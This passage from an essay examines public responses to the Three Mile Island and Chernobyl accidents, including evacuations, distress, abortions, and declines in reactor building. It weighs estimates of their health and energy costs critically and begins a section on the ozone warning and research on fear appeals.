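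On Friday morning the operators vented some radioactive gas. A helicopter measured 1,200 millirem an hour just above the plant's stack. By coincidence, staff at the NRC's headquarters near Washington had just calculated that a different, hypothetical release would give the same reading at ground level, where people could be exposed. They took the measurement as confirmation and advised the state to evacuate. A county official told radio listeners to prepare to leave. Governor Richard Thornburgh telephoned the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, who did not think an evacuation was necessary. Thornburgh then advised everyone within ten miles to stay indoors. A siren went off in Harrisburg. At about 12:30 Thornburgh advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave and closed the schools there.

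People who had heard on Thursday evening that the danger was over had received three different instructions by lunchtime on Friday. The last was cautious and medically defensible, because radiation is more harmful to fetuses and small children, but it was hard for anyone else to interpret. A couple with a seven-year-old, or a family living six miles from the plant, had to decide whether they were safe where a neighbour's toddler was not.

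Reports that afternoon mentioned a possible meltdown and a hydrogen bubble inside the reactor. On Saturday evening a news agency reported that the bubble could explode within two days. Harold Denton, the NRC official whom President Carter had sent to the plant, denied that an explosion was imminent. On Sunday Carter toured the plant, and engineers concluded that the reactor contained too little oxygen for the hydrogen to explode. The fear had come from a mistake within the NRC, so the press was not solely to blame.

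### Who left, and whether they panicked

That summer the NRC sponsored a telephone survey of about 1,500 households. Researchers planned to interview 450 within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles away, 200 between ten and fifteen, and the rest in twelve places up to 55 miles away. They included a disproportionate number of nearby households so they could compare people at different distances, and then had to weight the answers to estimate how many people had left in total.

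An estimated 144,000 of the 370,000 people within 15 miles of the plant left, although Thornburgh's advice to leave had applied to only a few thousand. The share who left was about 60% within five miles, 44% between five and ten miles, and 32% between ten and fifteen. Most left on Friday. Evacuees typically travelled about 100 miles and stayed away for an average of five days.

About nine in ten of those who left said the situation had seemed dangerous, and about eight in ten said the information had been confusing. Roughly three quarters had wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation. They gave these answers months later, when it was clear that nothing worse had happened, so some may have made their decisions sound more orderly than they were. But their behaviour supports their answers. The people nearest the plant were the most likely to leave. Most stayed with relatives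 or friends, very few used the public shelter in Hershey, and the roads were not overcrowded.

Most of this was not panic. Residents had cars, open roads and time, so the usual conditions for panic were missing. It is harder to say whether leaving was sensible for the many people who went without being advised to.

In hindsight, leaving achieved almost nothing. The average dose was smaller than the radiation a person receives in two days from natural and other everyday sources, so avoiding part of it was not worth a few days' wages. But families had to decide on Friday, before they knew the outcome. Hendrie himself said that day that if his wife were pregnant and they lived there with small children, he would get them out, because nobody knew what would happen. In a private meeting, he compared himself and Thornburgh to two blind men making decisions. Officials were soon preparing plans to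 evacuate people up to 20 miles away. A family 12 miles from the plant lost little by leaving early, and would have avoided the worst of the traffic if the danger had not passed.

That reasoning works less well if everyone follows it, because people who live far from a plant and leave early can block the roads for those who live closest. This did not happen in 1979, but it could have been a serious problem in a faster accident. Clear advice about who should stay, and why, might have kept many of the more distant families at home, but only if it came from officials they trusted. By Friday, few people had reason to trust the company or the NRC.

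### Radiation and distress

Two weeks after the accident, Carter appointed a commission of twelve under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate it. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979. It estimated the highest dose to any member of the public at about 70 millirem, less than a person would normally receive in a year. It expected the radiation to cause either no cancers or too few ever to detect among the hundreds of thousands that would occur anyway.

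Other official estimates were similar. Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, cite an average of 1.7 millirem in the Harrisburg area and a maximum of 83 millirem outside the plant. Some residents never accepted these figures, and in 1997 the epidemiologist Steve Wing reported more cancer among people who had lived downwind. If the official doses are even roughly right, the radiation cannot explain such an increase, so Wing's argument depended on the instruments having missed a much larger release. Most other researchers have not been persuaded.

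The Kemeny Commission concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental distress. The evidence came from surveys of about 2,500 people, analysed in *Technical Staff Analysis Report on Behavioral Effects* (Dohrenwend, Dohrenwend and colleagues, 1979). Dohrenwend and colleagues estimated that the accident had severely demoralised about 10% of household heads near the plant, in addition to the 15% or so who would have scored that badly at any time. People who lived within five miles and mothers of preschool children were among the most distressed. Teenagers whose families had left were more upset than those who had stayed, but the survey cannot show whether leaving upset them or the most frightened families were more likely to leave.

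Most people's distress faded quickly, and by July most were considerably less worried about their health. But workers at the plant were still more demoralised in August and September than workers at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant about 40 miles away, although neither group was very worried about its health or its jobs.

These results are weaker than the Illinois interviews from the Cuban crisis in one respect, because no one had interviewed the same people before the accident. The researchers instead used comparison groups, including mothers in Wilkes-Barre, about 90 miles away. The April survey, the one closest to the accident, also had only 50 respondents, so the 10% figure could easily be off by several points. It is still plausible that the accident severely upset tens of thousands of people for a short time.

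Distrust lasted longer than distress. Dohrenwend and colleagues found that distrust of the utilities and of state and federal authorities was high straight after the accident, fell somewhat by May, and remained above the national average through the summer. The workers also distrusted the authorities but generally trusted the utilities. The researchers considered all these reactions "comprehensible" given the threats people had faced. The lasting distrust does seem understandable, since residents had received false reassurance on Wednesday and Thursday and a mistaken warning on Friday.

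### *The China Syndrome* and national opinion

*The China Syndrome* opened in cinemas twelve days before the accident. In it, a television crew films a near-disaster at a nuclear plant and the company tries to conceal it. The title comes from a joke among engineers that a melting core would burn through the Earth to China. One character says that such an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. People in the nuclear industry had criticised the film as far-fetched, and the accident made them look foolish.

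The film gave reporters and viewers a ready-made picture of what a meltdown might do and how a company might behave, which is what Kasperson and colleagues mean by dramatisation. Its separate effect on opinion is almost impossible to measure because the accident followed so soon after its release. *The Day After* barely changed anyone's views on nuclear policy in 1983, and there is no strong reason to think this film would have done much more without a real accident.

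In July 1977, 69% of Americans polled by CBS News and the *New York Times* approved of building more nuclear power plants. In April 1979, after the accident, only 46% approved and 41% disapproved. The accident cannot explain the whole drop, because the polls were nearly two years apart and other surveys suggest that support was already slipping.

In 1994, the sociologists Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap collected three decades of these polls. Supporters of new reactors outnumbered opponents for most of the 1970s. Support fell sharply after Three Mile Island and recovered a little, but opposition grew over the next seven years even though most people had no new accident to worry about. Opponents were in the majority by the early 1980s, and opposition rose again after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986.

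One explanation is stigma, which can outlast news coverage of the event. Another is that reactors were easier to oppose than missiles. People could object to a particular plant near their home, and a state or local government could often delay it. People can also express disapproval in a poll without being worried, and many who opposed new reactors probably gave them little thought.

### A better-run industry

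The accident did limited harm but showed that a larger one was possible. The industry had already missed a less visible warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. They noticed the problem in time, and the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that had designed both plants warned colleagues that the same mistake could leave a reactor core uncovered, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

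The Kemeny Commission mostly blamed people and organisations rather than equipment. It criticised the operators' training, the company, the reactor's designer and the NRC. It recommended replacing the five commissioners who ran the NRC with a single administrator. To the industry's relief, it did not call for a moratorium on new plants. Carter kept the five commissioners, replaced Hendrie as chairman and gave the position more power. The NRC paused licensing for about a year, then required better control rooms, more training on simulators and emergency plans for the ten miles around each plant.

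The commission also told the industry to set its own standards of excellence, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The utilities had already agreed to do so, and in December 1979 they opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant, and grades it. It also circulates reports of equipment failures and mistakes, so a report like the one from Davis-Besse should now reach every operator.

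INPO cannot fine a company or revoke a licence. It relies on the companies' common interest, since an accident at one plant could close all of them. It tells utility heads one another's grades at private meetings, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums. At Peach Bottom, this peer pressure worked much better after the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the company's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

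American reactors became more reliable after the accident. A typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. Poberejsky and Gex note that reactors produced about 60% of their maximum possible output until 1985 and about 90% by 2000. These are indirect measures of safety, but operators have fewer chances to make a bad situation worse when a plant rarely fails unexpectedly. No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island.

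Fear of another accident was one of several reasons. Utilities also earn more when their reactors run steadily, and their staff were gaining experience anyway. But INPO opened within nine months of the accident, and it is hard to see why competing companies would have agreed to inspect one another so soon without that fear. Creating INPO was effective action, but it did little to restore public trust, partly because INPO keeps its grades secret.

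### Did the accident stop new reactors?

American utilities had nearly stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, though Americans often say the accident ended nuclear plant construction. Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the real cost of building a reactor more than doubled between 1971 and 1978.

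Hultman and Koomey found that 40% of all reactor cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex reply that even more came between 1979 and 1984. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors already under construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Giving up a half-built reactor loses a utility a great deal of money, so something had clearly changed. The accident may have been one cause, since new safety rules meant expensive redesigns and delays. Very high interest rates and another fall in demand after the 1979 oil shock came at about the same time and may also have contributed.

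Poberejsky and Gex try to isolate the accident's effect using a method called synthetic control. It combines data from several other countries into an artificial comparison country, weighted to resemble the United States before 1979. They attribute any later gap between the two to the accident. They conclude that without it, the United States could have had 200 more reactors today, for a total of roughly three times its present fleet.

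They apply the same method to patents and estimate that one class, for obtaining energy from radioactive sources, is worth about $3 billion less than it would have been without the accident. They also find that reactors became more powerful as this kind of knowledge accumulated, and infer that without the accident American reactors would have been about three times as powerful and nuclear power could have supplied about 94% of the grid, compared with 18% now. Replacing fossil fuels on that scale would have avoided some 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and 2.3 million early deaths from air pollution.

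These numbers are probably much too high. The method assumes that nothing else pushed the United States away from the comparison countries after 1979. But reactors take many years to build, so construction could still be strong in 1979 even though orders had collapsed five years earlier. The estimate would then count a decline that was already coming as an effect of the accident. The accident also affected other countries, which could make the estimate too low, though that seems a smaller problem.

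The patent evidence is even less convincing. Inventors have less reason to develop reactors when nobody is ordering them, whatever caused orders to stop. And if more research would have tripled a reactor's power, the countries that kept building would probably have larger reactors. The biggest designs reached nearly 1.5 gigawatts by the late 1970s, and the biggest reactors today produce less than 2 gigawatts.

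Rising costs and weak demand had stopped new reactor orders before 1979. The evidence suggests that the accident made it harder to resume orders later and more expensive to finish reactors already under construction, though dozens of those did open in the 1980s. The accident's effect on energy may still have done more harm than its radiation. Even if Poberejsky and Gex overestimated the early deaths a hundredfold, the remaining 23,000 would far exceed any official estimate of deaths from the release.

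Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, was shut for refuelling when the accident began and stayed shut for more than six years. In a 1982 advisory vote, voters in three nearby counties opposed a restart by about two to one, but the NRC let the reactor reopen in 1985. It ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. In September 2024 the owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for its data centres. It later set 2027 as the target. Unit 2 will not reopen, and monitoring of the site will continue until its decommissioning is complete.

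## Protective action that does harm: Chernobyl

Leaving the area around Three Mile Island was a reasonable precaution because, although it made most families only slightly safer, it cost them just a few days' wages. Some of the precautions people took after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 did far more harm. Women in countries with very little fallout ended pregnancies they had wanted, and governments may have given up reactors whose replacements, often coal plants, did more harm than the reactors would have. Near Chernobyl itself, children went on drinking contaminated milk because nobody had told their parents to stop giving it to them.

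### When protection is excessive

A protective act is an overreaction if it does more harm than it prevents, whether the person taking it is terrified or calm. Throwing away fresh milk for two months after a nearby reactor explodes does little harm and has a real benefit. Closing a well-run reactor and burning coal instead may do a great deal of damage.

People usually have to act before they know how large the danger is, so it is fairer to judge them by what they had reason to believe and the act by its results. Someone who follows a doctor's mistaken advice can behave reasonably and still end up worse off.

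### The Soviet delay

Operators' mistakes and serious design flaws destroyed Chernobyl's Unit 4 during a safety test early on 26 April. The reactor burned for more than a week, and about 70% of the fallout landed in Belarus, according to Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents. It acknowledged the accident to the world on 28 April, after air monitors in Sweden detected the radiation.

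The most damaging failure to warn people was about food. Radioactive iodine-131 fell on grass, and cows passed it into their milk, as they had with strontium-90 in the 1950s. The thyroid collects iodine, and a child's thyroid is especially sensitive to radiation. But iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so less than 1% is left after eight weeks. If warned, parents could have prevented much of the harm by giving their children powdered milk until early summer.

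*A Comprehensive Review of the Progress and Evaluation of the Thyroid Ultrasound Examination Program*, which is mainly about the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, contrasts the response there with the one at Chernobyl. The Japanese authorities disposed of raw milk and other contaminated food, whereas people around Chernobyl did not know about the accident and kept eating and drinking as usual. They also lacked iodine in their diet, so their thyroids absorbed more radioactive iodine. The Soviet authorities handed out millions of doses of potassium iodide, which fills the thyroid with harmless iodine, but the drug works well only if people take it before exposure or within hours of it.

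Before the accident, childhood thyroid cancer was extremely rare in Belarus, at about 0.5 cases per million children a year. By 1993 the rate was about 40 per million in girls and 20 per million in boys, according to *Clinical Experiences with Radiation Induced Thyroid Cancer after Chernobyl*. The UN's scientific committee on radiation later counted more than 19,000 cases between 1991 and 2015 among people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident, and attributed about a quarter of them to radiation. The share was about 60% for those who had been under five, according to Светът на здравето's summary of the committee's findings, *Какви са последиците за здравето 40 години след Чернобил?*. Many of the cases not attributed to radiation would have appeared anyway as the children grew up, or were found because doctors were looking for them. Treatment usually works, and by 2005 doctors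 had recorded 15 deaths. A timely ban on local milk could have prevented many of the several thousand cases attributed to radiation.

The secrecy also made later protection more frightening. *The Long-Run Consequences of Chernobyl* (Danzer and Danzer, 2014) describes how the Soviet government played down the accident while setting up a compulsory medical registry, testing blood and screening local food. Many people concluded from these measures that they were in serious danger, even where doses were low. Danzer and Danzer matched fallout maps to a Ukrainian survey taken about 20 years later, excluding clean-up workers and resettled people. An extra dose equal to one year of natural background radiation was associated with more depression and a drop in life satisfaction of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They attribute this to worry, because such doses are too small to have made people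 noticeably ill. Farming restrictions in the more contaminated districts may also have contributed.

### Why estimates of the death toll differ

Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within months. According to a panel of more than 100 scientists, whose findings WHO announced in *Chernobyl* (2005), experts had directly attributed fewer than 50 deaths to radiation by mid-2005. The panel thought the total could eventually reach 4,000.

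That figure covers about 600,000 people. Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health* breaks it down into 47 emergency workers, nine children with thyroid cancer, and about 3,940 predicted cancer deaths among clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas. Critics objected that most of the radioactivity had fallen elsewhere. The WHO's cancer research agency, IARC (2018), estimates about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. The uncertainty range is 6,700 to 38,000, according to openDemocracy.

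Other estimates are higher still. In April 2026, Jim Smith, a Chernobyl researcher at the University of Portsmouth, suggested a total of 15,000 to 25,000 in TSN's *Через 40 років після Чорнобиля*. Transcend Media Service's *Chernobyl's Ongoing Toll* defends 40,000, and Danzer and Danzer cite a Greenpeace estimate of almost 200,000.

Nearly all the deaths in these totals are predictions from a model. The usual model, linear no-threshold, assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small. The risk of a fatal cancer is commonly assumed to be 5% per sievert. At that rate, if a million people each receive a thousandth of a sievert (one millisievert), the model predicts 50 deaths. The total therefore depends heavily on how many people with very small doses the researchers include. Most of Europe's population was exposed to some fallout, so even a tiny risk per person can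 add thousands of deaths.

Nobody can check the death toll by counting, because a few thousand extra deaths would be undetectable among the many millions that cancer causes anyway. Apart from thyroid cancer in the most contaminated regions, IARC found no increase in European cancer rates that it could clearly attribute to the accident. The IARC figure seems a sensible middle estimate because it covers the whole continent, but the true number could be several times lower if very small doses do little or no harm.

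### Abortions in countries with little fallout

Radiation can damage a fetus, but doctors generally do not expect birth defects below about 100 millisieverts. In Greece the accident added less than one millisievert to people's exposure, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013). People normally receive more than that in a year from natural sources. Few pregnant women could have known this in May 1986. People dread radiation, news from the Soviet Union was unreliable, and some doctors advised abortion.

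*The victims of Chernobyl in Greece* (Trichopoulos, Zavitsanos and colleagues, 1987) used a sharp fall in births in January 1987 to estimate that women had aborted 23% of early pregnancies in May 1986. Greece had a little over 110,000 births a year, so if the estimate applies to a single month's conceptions, it implies about 2,000 abortions.

Babies born in January 1987 were mostly conceived between about 10 April and 10 May 1986, so many of the women were already pregnant when they heard the news. Couples' decisions to delay having a child can therefore explain only part of the January fall. They could explain more of a fall in February or March.

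In Italy, most of the couples who changed their plans after the accident seem to have waited a few months. *Reduction of births in Italy after the Chernobyl accident* (1990) reports that the birth rate fell by 7.2% in February 1987, and that births then rose 4.8% above the expected level between April and June. The first six months of the year had 264,241 births, slightly more than the 263,659 expected. Abortions rose in Campania, in the south, by 12.7% in June 1986 and 4.3% in August, and in Lombardy, in the north, by 1.6% in June and 3.4% in July. Lazio, the region around Rome, had no increase.

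Denmark recorded abortions directly, and *Legally induced abortions in Denmark after Chernobyl* (1991) found that the rate rose slightly in the months after the accident, especially in the regions where radiation had increased most. Doses were so low that almost no extra birth defects were likely. The study concludes that public debate and anxiety "caused" (the quotation marks are in the original) more fetal deaths than the accident did.

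Fear did not lead to abortions everywhere. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *Increase in Induced Abortions in Europe* lists no increase in Sweden, Norway or Hungary, although parts of Sweden received far more fallout than Denmark. Hungary did not permit abortion on grounds of radiation unless the dose to the fetus exceeded 100 millisieverts, and no dose was that high. Births still fell in all three countries in early 1987, according to *Reduction in live births in Japan nine months after the Fukushima nuclear accident*, so people there were probably worried too and put off getting pregnant for a few months, which does much less harm than ending a pregnancy.

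Melikhova (2013), in *Changes in Induced Abortion Statistics in 1986*, rejects the idea that fear caused a rise in abortions. Melikhova, who worked at the nuclear safety institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, checked official figures for 15 European countries and found a significant increase only in Greece and Slovakia. Both had legalised abortion that year, which would have raised the official count anyway. She also found no significant rise in Soviet Ukraine or Belarus, and argues that the earlier studies had neglected long-term trends.

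Her criticism seriously weakens any claim based on registered abortions in Greece. It applies less to the estimate by Trichopoulos and colleagues, which was based on births, though births can fall for reasons other than abortion. National totals can also hide a local or brief increase like the one in Campania. Most of this evidence is compatible with a few thousand extra abortions across Europe, many of them in Greece.

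Since 1987, people have repeated a much larger number, claiming that 100,000 to 200,000 women in Western Europe aborted wanted pregnancies on mistaken medical advice. Vice's *Why Hundreds of Thousands of Women Ended Their Pregnancies After Chernobyl* repeats the claim from a medical journal, which credited it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Western Europe had about four million births a year, so that many abortions would equal about 30 to 60 percent of a typical month's births. Statisticians could hardly have missed such a drop, and Italy had as many births as expected.

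The doses may not have been harmless. Mehic (2023) reports in *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* that economists found Swedish children born in regions with high fallout later did worse at school, particularly in mathematics. There was no effect on birth weight or on deaths among newborns. If radiation was responsible, the danger to a fetus was greater than the authorities thought, but lower marks are still a much smaller harm than losing a wanted pregnancy. Where women did end pregnancies because they feared radiation, it was an overreaction given the harm involved, and the doctors who recommended it bear more of the blame than the women who trusted them.

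### Fewer new reactors

The potential harm is far larger in energy policy. About 20 new reactors a year began operating worldwide in the 15 years before the accident, and five years after it the average was four, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. Makarin and colleagues try to measure how much of this decline came from Chernobyl, who encouraged it, and how much harm it did through air pollution.

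The data cover the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant and give the number of operating reactors in each country every year. In the simplest comparison, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident than before. Among the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, the average country added about 0.7 fewer a year. The other 19 countries showed no change in this comparison, but they added about 0.3 fewer a year once the researchers allowed for income or for each country's own trend.

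Makarin and colleagues suspect that fossil-fuel interests exploited the public's fear, a tactic that would have worked best where voters and lobbyists have the most influence. They look for evidence of this in the United States and Britain.

In the American data, 381 fossil-fuel companies gave money to political campaigns between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power. After the accident, the same member tended to vote against nuclear power more often when he or she had received more fossil-fuel money. The shift was largest on close votes and on 37 bills that directly affected nuclear investment.

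The companies' donations also rose by about 40% relative to other firms' in the 1986 election cycle, but the evidence for this is much weaker. The increase is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, more companies gave but their gifts did not clearly get bigger, and the cycle began more than a year before the accident.

The researchers also used ChatGPT to sort articles from the three largest daily newspapers in each state, covering six months before and after the accident. Papers that already carried more fossil-fuel advertising became more hostile to nuclear power. Twice as much advertising was associated with roughly 20% more anti-nuclear articles. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising after the accident, so any influence probably came from editors who wanted to keep existing advertisers. Papers in coal and oil regions may also have reflected their readers' views.

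British mining unions openly sponsored some Labour candidates. After Chernobyl, the MPs they sponsored made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs, when the average for all MPs was 0.02. They did not start to speak more about health or clean air in general, and MPs sponsored by other unions showed no similar change. However, the gap opened in 1987, in the run-up to a general election, rather than straight after the accident. Of all the anti-nuclear speeches, 10% mentioned Chernobyl and 43% mentioned coal. The mining-sponsored MPs had good reason to oppose nuclear power even without the accident, because Margaret Thatcher's government, which had defeated a long miners' strike in 1985, saw it as a way to depend less on coal.

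This is reasonable evidence that people with an interest in coal, oil and gas used the fear, but it cannot show how many reactors they stopped. Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), an economist's commentary, treats such lobbying as a normal part of democracy and the figures on reactors and pollution as more interesting.

### How the estimate of 318 million life-years is built

The study's most quoted result is that the slowdown caused the loss of about 318 million years of life worldwide. The calculation has five steps.

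1. Each of the 34 countries added 0.301 fewer reactors a year than before, for 38 years. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 389 missing reactors.
2. Satellite images from 2001 to 2020 show how hazy the air was over the city nearest each nuclear plant. Makarin and colleagues estimate how much the haze falls once a plant starts operating.
3. A NASA formula converts the haze into a concentration of fine particles, the kind of air pollution that does most harm to health.
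4. The University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index converts cleaner air into longer life expectancy. Multiplying this by the number of people affected gives an average of 816,058 life-years for each plant.
5. Multiplying 389 by 816,058 gives roughly 318 million.

By the same method, the United States lost 173 reactors and 141 million life-years, and Britain 40 reactors and 33 million.

Makarin and colleagues warn that these estimates "should not be interpreted literally". Their pollution data begin 15 years after the accident, and a new plant may replace more or less fossil fuel now than it would have in the 1980s. They also could not put a value on the accidents that extra reactors might have caused. They offer the figure only to show that the harm to health was probably large. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* is one of the articles that reported the figure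 to a wider public.

There are two other reasons to think the figure is too high. The first step counts reactors, but the pollution estimate is for whole plants, many of which have two or more reactors. The calculation also appears to assign the same benefit to a reactor that would have opened last year as to one that would have opened in 1987, although people near the newer reactor would have breathed cleaner air for far less time.

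The main objection is to the figure of 389 missing reactors, which is based on the assumption that without Chernobyl, countries would have kept adding reactors until 2024 as fast as they had during the boom. But part of the decline was already coming, as it was at the time of Three Mile Island. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before Chernobyl, so openings were bound to fall once the old orders ran out. Yet the United States accounts for almost half of the 318 million life-years.

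Demand had also changed. Scientific American reports that in 1974 the American government expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have supplied all its electricity that year. These earlier changes would lead one to expect some of the sudden drop in openings after 1986 that Makarin and colleagues present as evidence of Chernobyl's effect.

Chernobyl could still have had a quick effect by delaying or stopping reactors already under construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the research, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Some governments also clearly changed policy because of the accident. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and the country had closed all its reactors by 1990.

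Even a small part of the estimated loss would be serious. Suppose that fear of accidents caused a twentieth of it, or about 16 million lost life-years. If Chernobyl eventually kills 16,000 people and each loses 15 years, the total will be 240,000 life-years. The missing reactors would have had to cause more than 60 accidents of that size for their absence to save life-years overall. This comparison leaves out the mental distress, the abandoned land and the nearly one trillion dollars that Carnegie Endowment (2026) says has been spent on clean-up and compensation. But these would not easily make up such a large difference, so whether the slowdown was an overreaction depends mostly on how much of it fear caused.

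The slowdown may also have made the remaining reactors more dangerous. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl the average reactor in democracies became almost four years older relative to those in other countries, as old plants stayed open to meet demand. Records of past incidents suggest that older reactors and older designs have more accidents. The added risk is a prediction from a statistical model that does not account for every later improvement, but it weakens the safety argument against building new reactors.

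### Swedish voters and German closures

Fear could affect voting without the help of lobbyists. Most of the fallout in Sweden fell with the rain on the night of 28 April, so neighbouring municipalities could receive very different amounts. Mehic uses this chance variation to test whether fallout affected the 1988 parliamentary election, in which the Green Party won 5.5% of the vote and its first seats.

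Aircraft had measured radioactive caesium on the ground in each municipality. Where caesium levels were one standard deviation higher, the Green vote rose by about 0.19 of a standard deviation more between 1985 and 1988. In the most contaminated municipalities, the Green vote was about one standard deviation higher. The effect was weaker in 1991 and 1994 and undetectable after that. Turnout did not change, so the Greens seem to have drawn existing voters from other parties, mainly the governing Social Democrats. The mass death of seals along the coast in 1988 also helped the Greens, but controlling for it barely changed the results.

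In surveys, people in contaminated areas were more worried than others about cancer, but no more worried about an accident at a Swedish reactor. The difference was larger among people who read a local newspaper almost every day. The concern about cancer had some basis, since the Swedish authorities expect about 300 extra cancer deaths over 50 years.

Sweden did not rush to close its reactors after this shift in votes. Nuclear power supplied about half of the country's electricity, and the Social Democrats feared for industrial jobs. Six of the 12 reactors were still running in 2023. Mehic argues that the Greens' success contributed to the government's decision in 1990 to tax carbon, after which emissions from transport fell by about 11%. Fear of radiation may therefore have indirectly helped to reduce the danger from climate change.

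Germany went much further after the 2011 Fukushima accident, shutting eight of its 17 reactors within months and the last three in 2023. In a 2022 study cited by Makarin and colleagues, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found that fossil-fuel plants replaced much of the lost electricity and that local air pollution rose. They estimated the cost to society at three to eight billion euros a year.

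This is better evidence of overreaction than the global estimate, because it concerns reactors that already existed rather than ones that might have been built. The closures removed some risk of a serious accident, but they would be justified on safety grounds only if removing that risk was worth several billion euros a year. That seems unlikely for reactors that had run for decades without a major release. The closures also had causes other than Fukushima. An earlier government had agreed in 2000 to phase out nuclear power, and Chancellor Angela Merkel had extended the reactors' lives only in 2010. Fukushima led her to reverse that decision, but some of the reactors would probably have closed eventually without the accident.

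### Safer reactors and faster warnings

Some of the responses to Chernobyl were useful and cost comparatively little. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design with two dangerous faults. The reaction could speed up when the cooling water boiled away, and the control rods meant to stop the reaction could briefly strengthen it as they went in. Engineers studied all the remaining RBMK reactors, changed their fuel and control rods, and made their shutdown systems faster. GZERO Media (2026) reports that other countries also adopted faster shutdown systems. These changes lowered the chance of another such explosion, and the last reactor at Chernobyl was able to run until 2000.

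In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted two conventions at the IAEA. The first requires a country to promptly notify the IAEA and other countries of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across its borders. In the second, governments promise to help one another in a radiological emergency. The notification convention addresses Sweden's problem in April 1986, when it had to discover the accident with its own instruments. But it does not require a government to inform the people who live beside the reactor.

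## Warnings with an available remedy: the ozone layer

The warning about the ozone layer reached people while they could still act on it, whereas nobody told parents near Chernobyl in time that powdered milk would protect their children. In 1974 Molina and Rowland warned that the CFC gases in many spray cans could destroy ozone. Anyone who was worried could buy a roll-on deodorant instead, and many people did so before any national law required it. Public fear clearly helped drive people away from spray cans, but historians and political scientists disagree about how much it contributed to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

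### Perceived efficacy

Perceived efficacy is the belief that a remedy exists, works and is within one's power. The belief can be wrong. A family that took potassium iodide a week after the Chernobyl explosion may have felt protected, though the pills could do little by then. Bertrand Russell was describing low perceived efficacy when he complained that people thought private individuals could do nothing about nuclear policy.

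Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, made the idea central to her 1992 "extended parallel process model". The model is meant to explain why the same frightening message leads one person to act and another to turn away.

1. People first judge the threat. They consider how bad it would be and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and consider the remedy. They ask whether it works and whether they could carry it out.
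3. If they think they could, and that it would work, they try to control the danger by following the advice.
4. Otherwise they try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or decide that someone is manipulating them.

Fear control resembles Lifton's psychic numbing, but Witte's model is easier to test because it predicts when people should turn away.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and about 27,000 people. In a typical experiment, researchers show one group a frightening message that recommends an action, and another group a milder message or none. They then measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening message moved people in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who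 saw the frightening message would be more persuaded about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

The average effect was 0.43 (about 62% by the same conversion) for messages that told people the remedy worked or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 (about 56%) for messages that did not. This supports a weak version of Witte's model, in which a remedy makes a frightening message more persuasive. On average, Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find the effect predicted by a stronger version, in which fear without a remedy makes people less likely to act.

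The gap between 0.43 and 0.21 comes mostly from comparing different experiments, whose messages may have differed in other ways too. A better test varies the remedy within one experiment. Most experiments that did this also found a larger effect with a remedy, but not all. In a 2009 study of smokers by Wong and Cappella, a threat had no effect when the message about quitting was discouraging (−0.01) and a large effect when it was encouraging (0.81). Ordoñana and colleagues, also in 2009, found about the same effect with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59), though they had fewer than 50 people in each comparison.

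Very frightening messages did not clearly work better than moderately frightening ones. In the 21 samples that allowed a fair test, the difference was −0.05, with enough uncertainty that a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Messages worked better when they asked people to do something only once, such as get vaccinated (an effect of 0.43), than when they asked for a lasting change of habit (0.21).

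### From the laboratory to a national campaign

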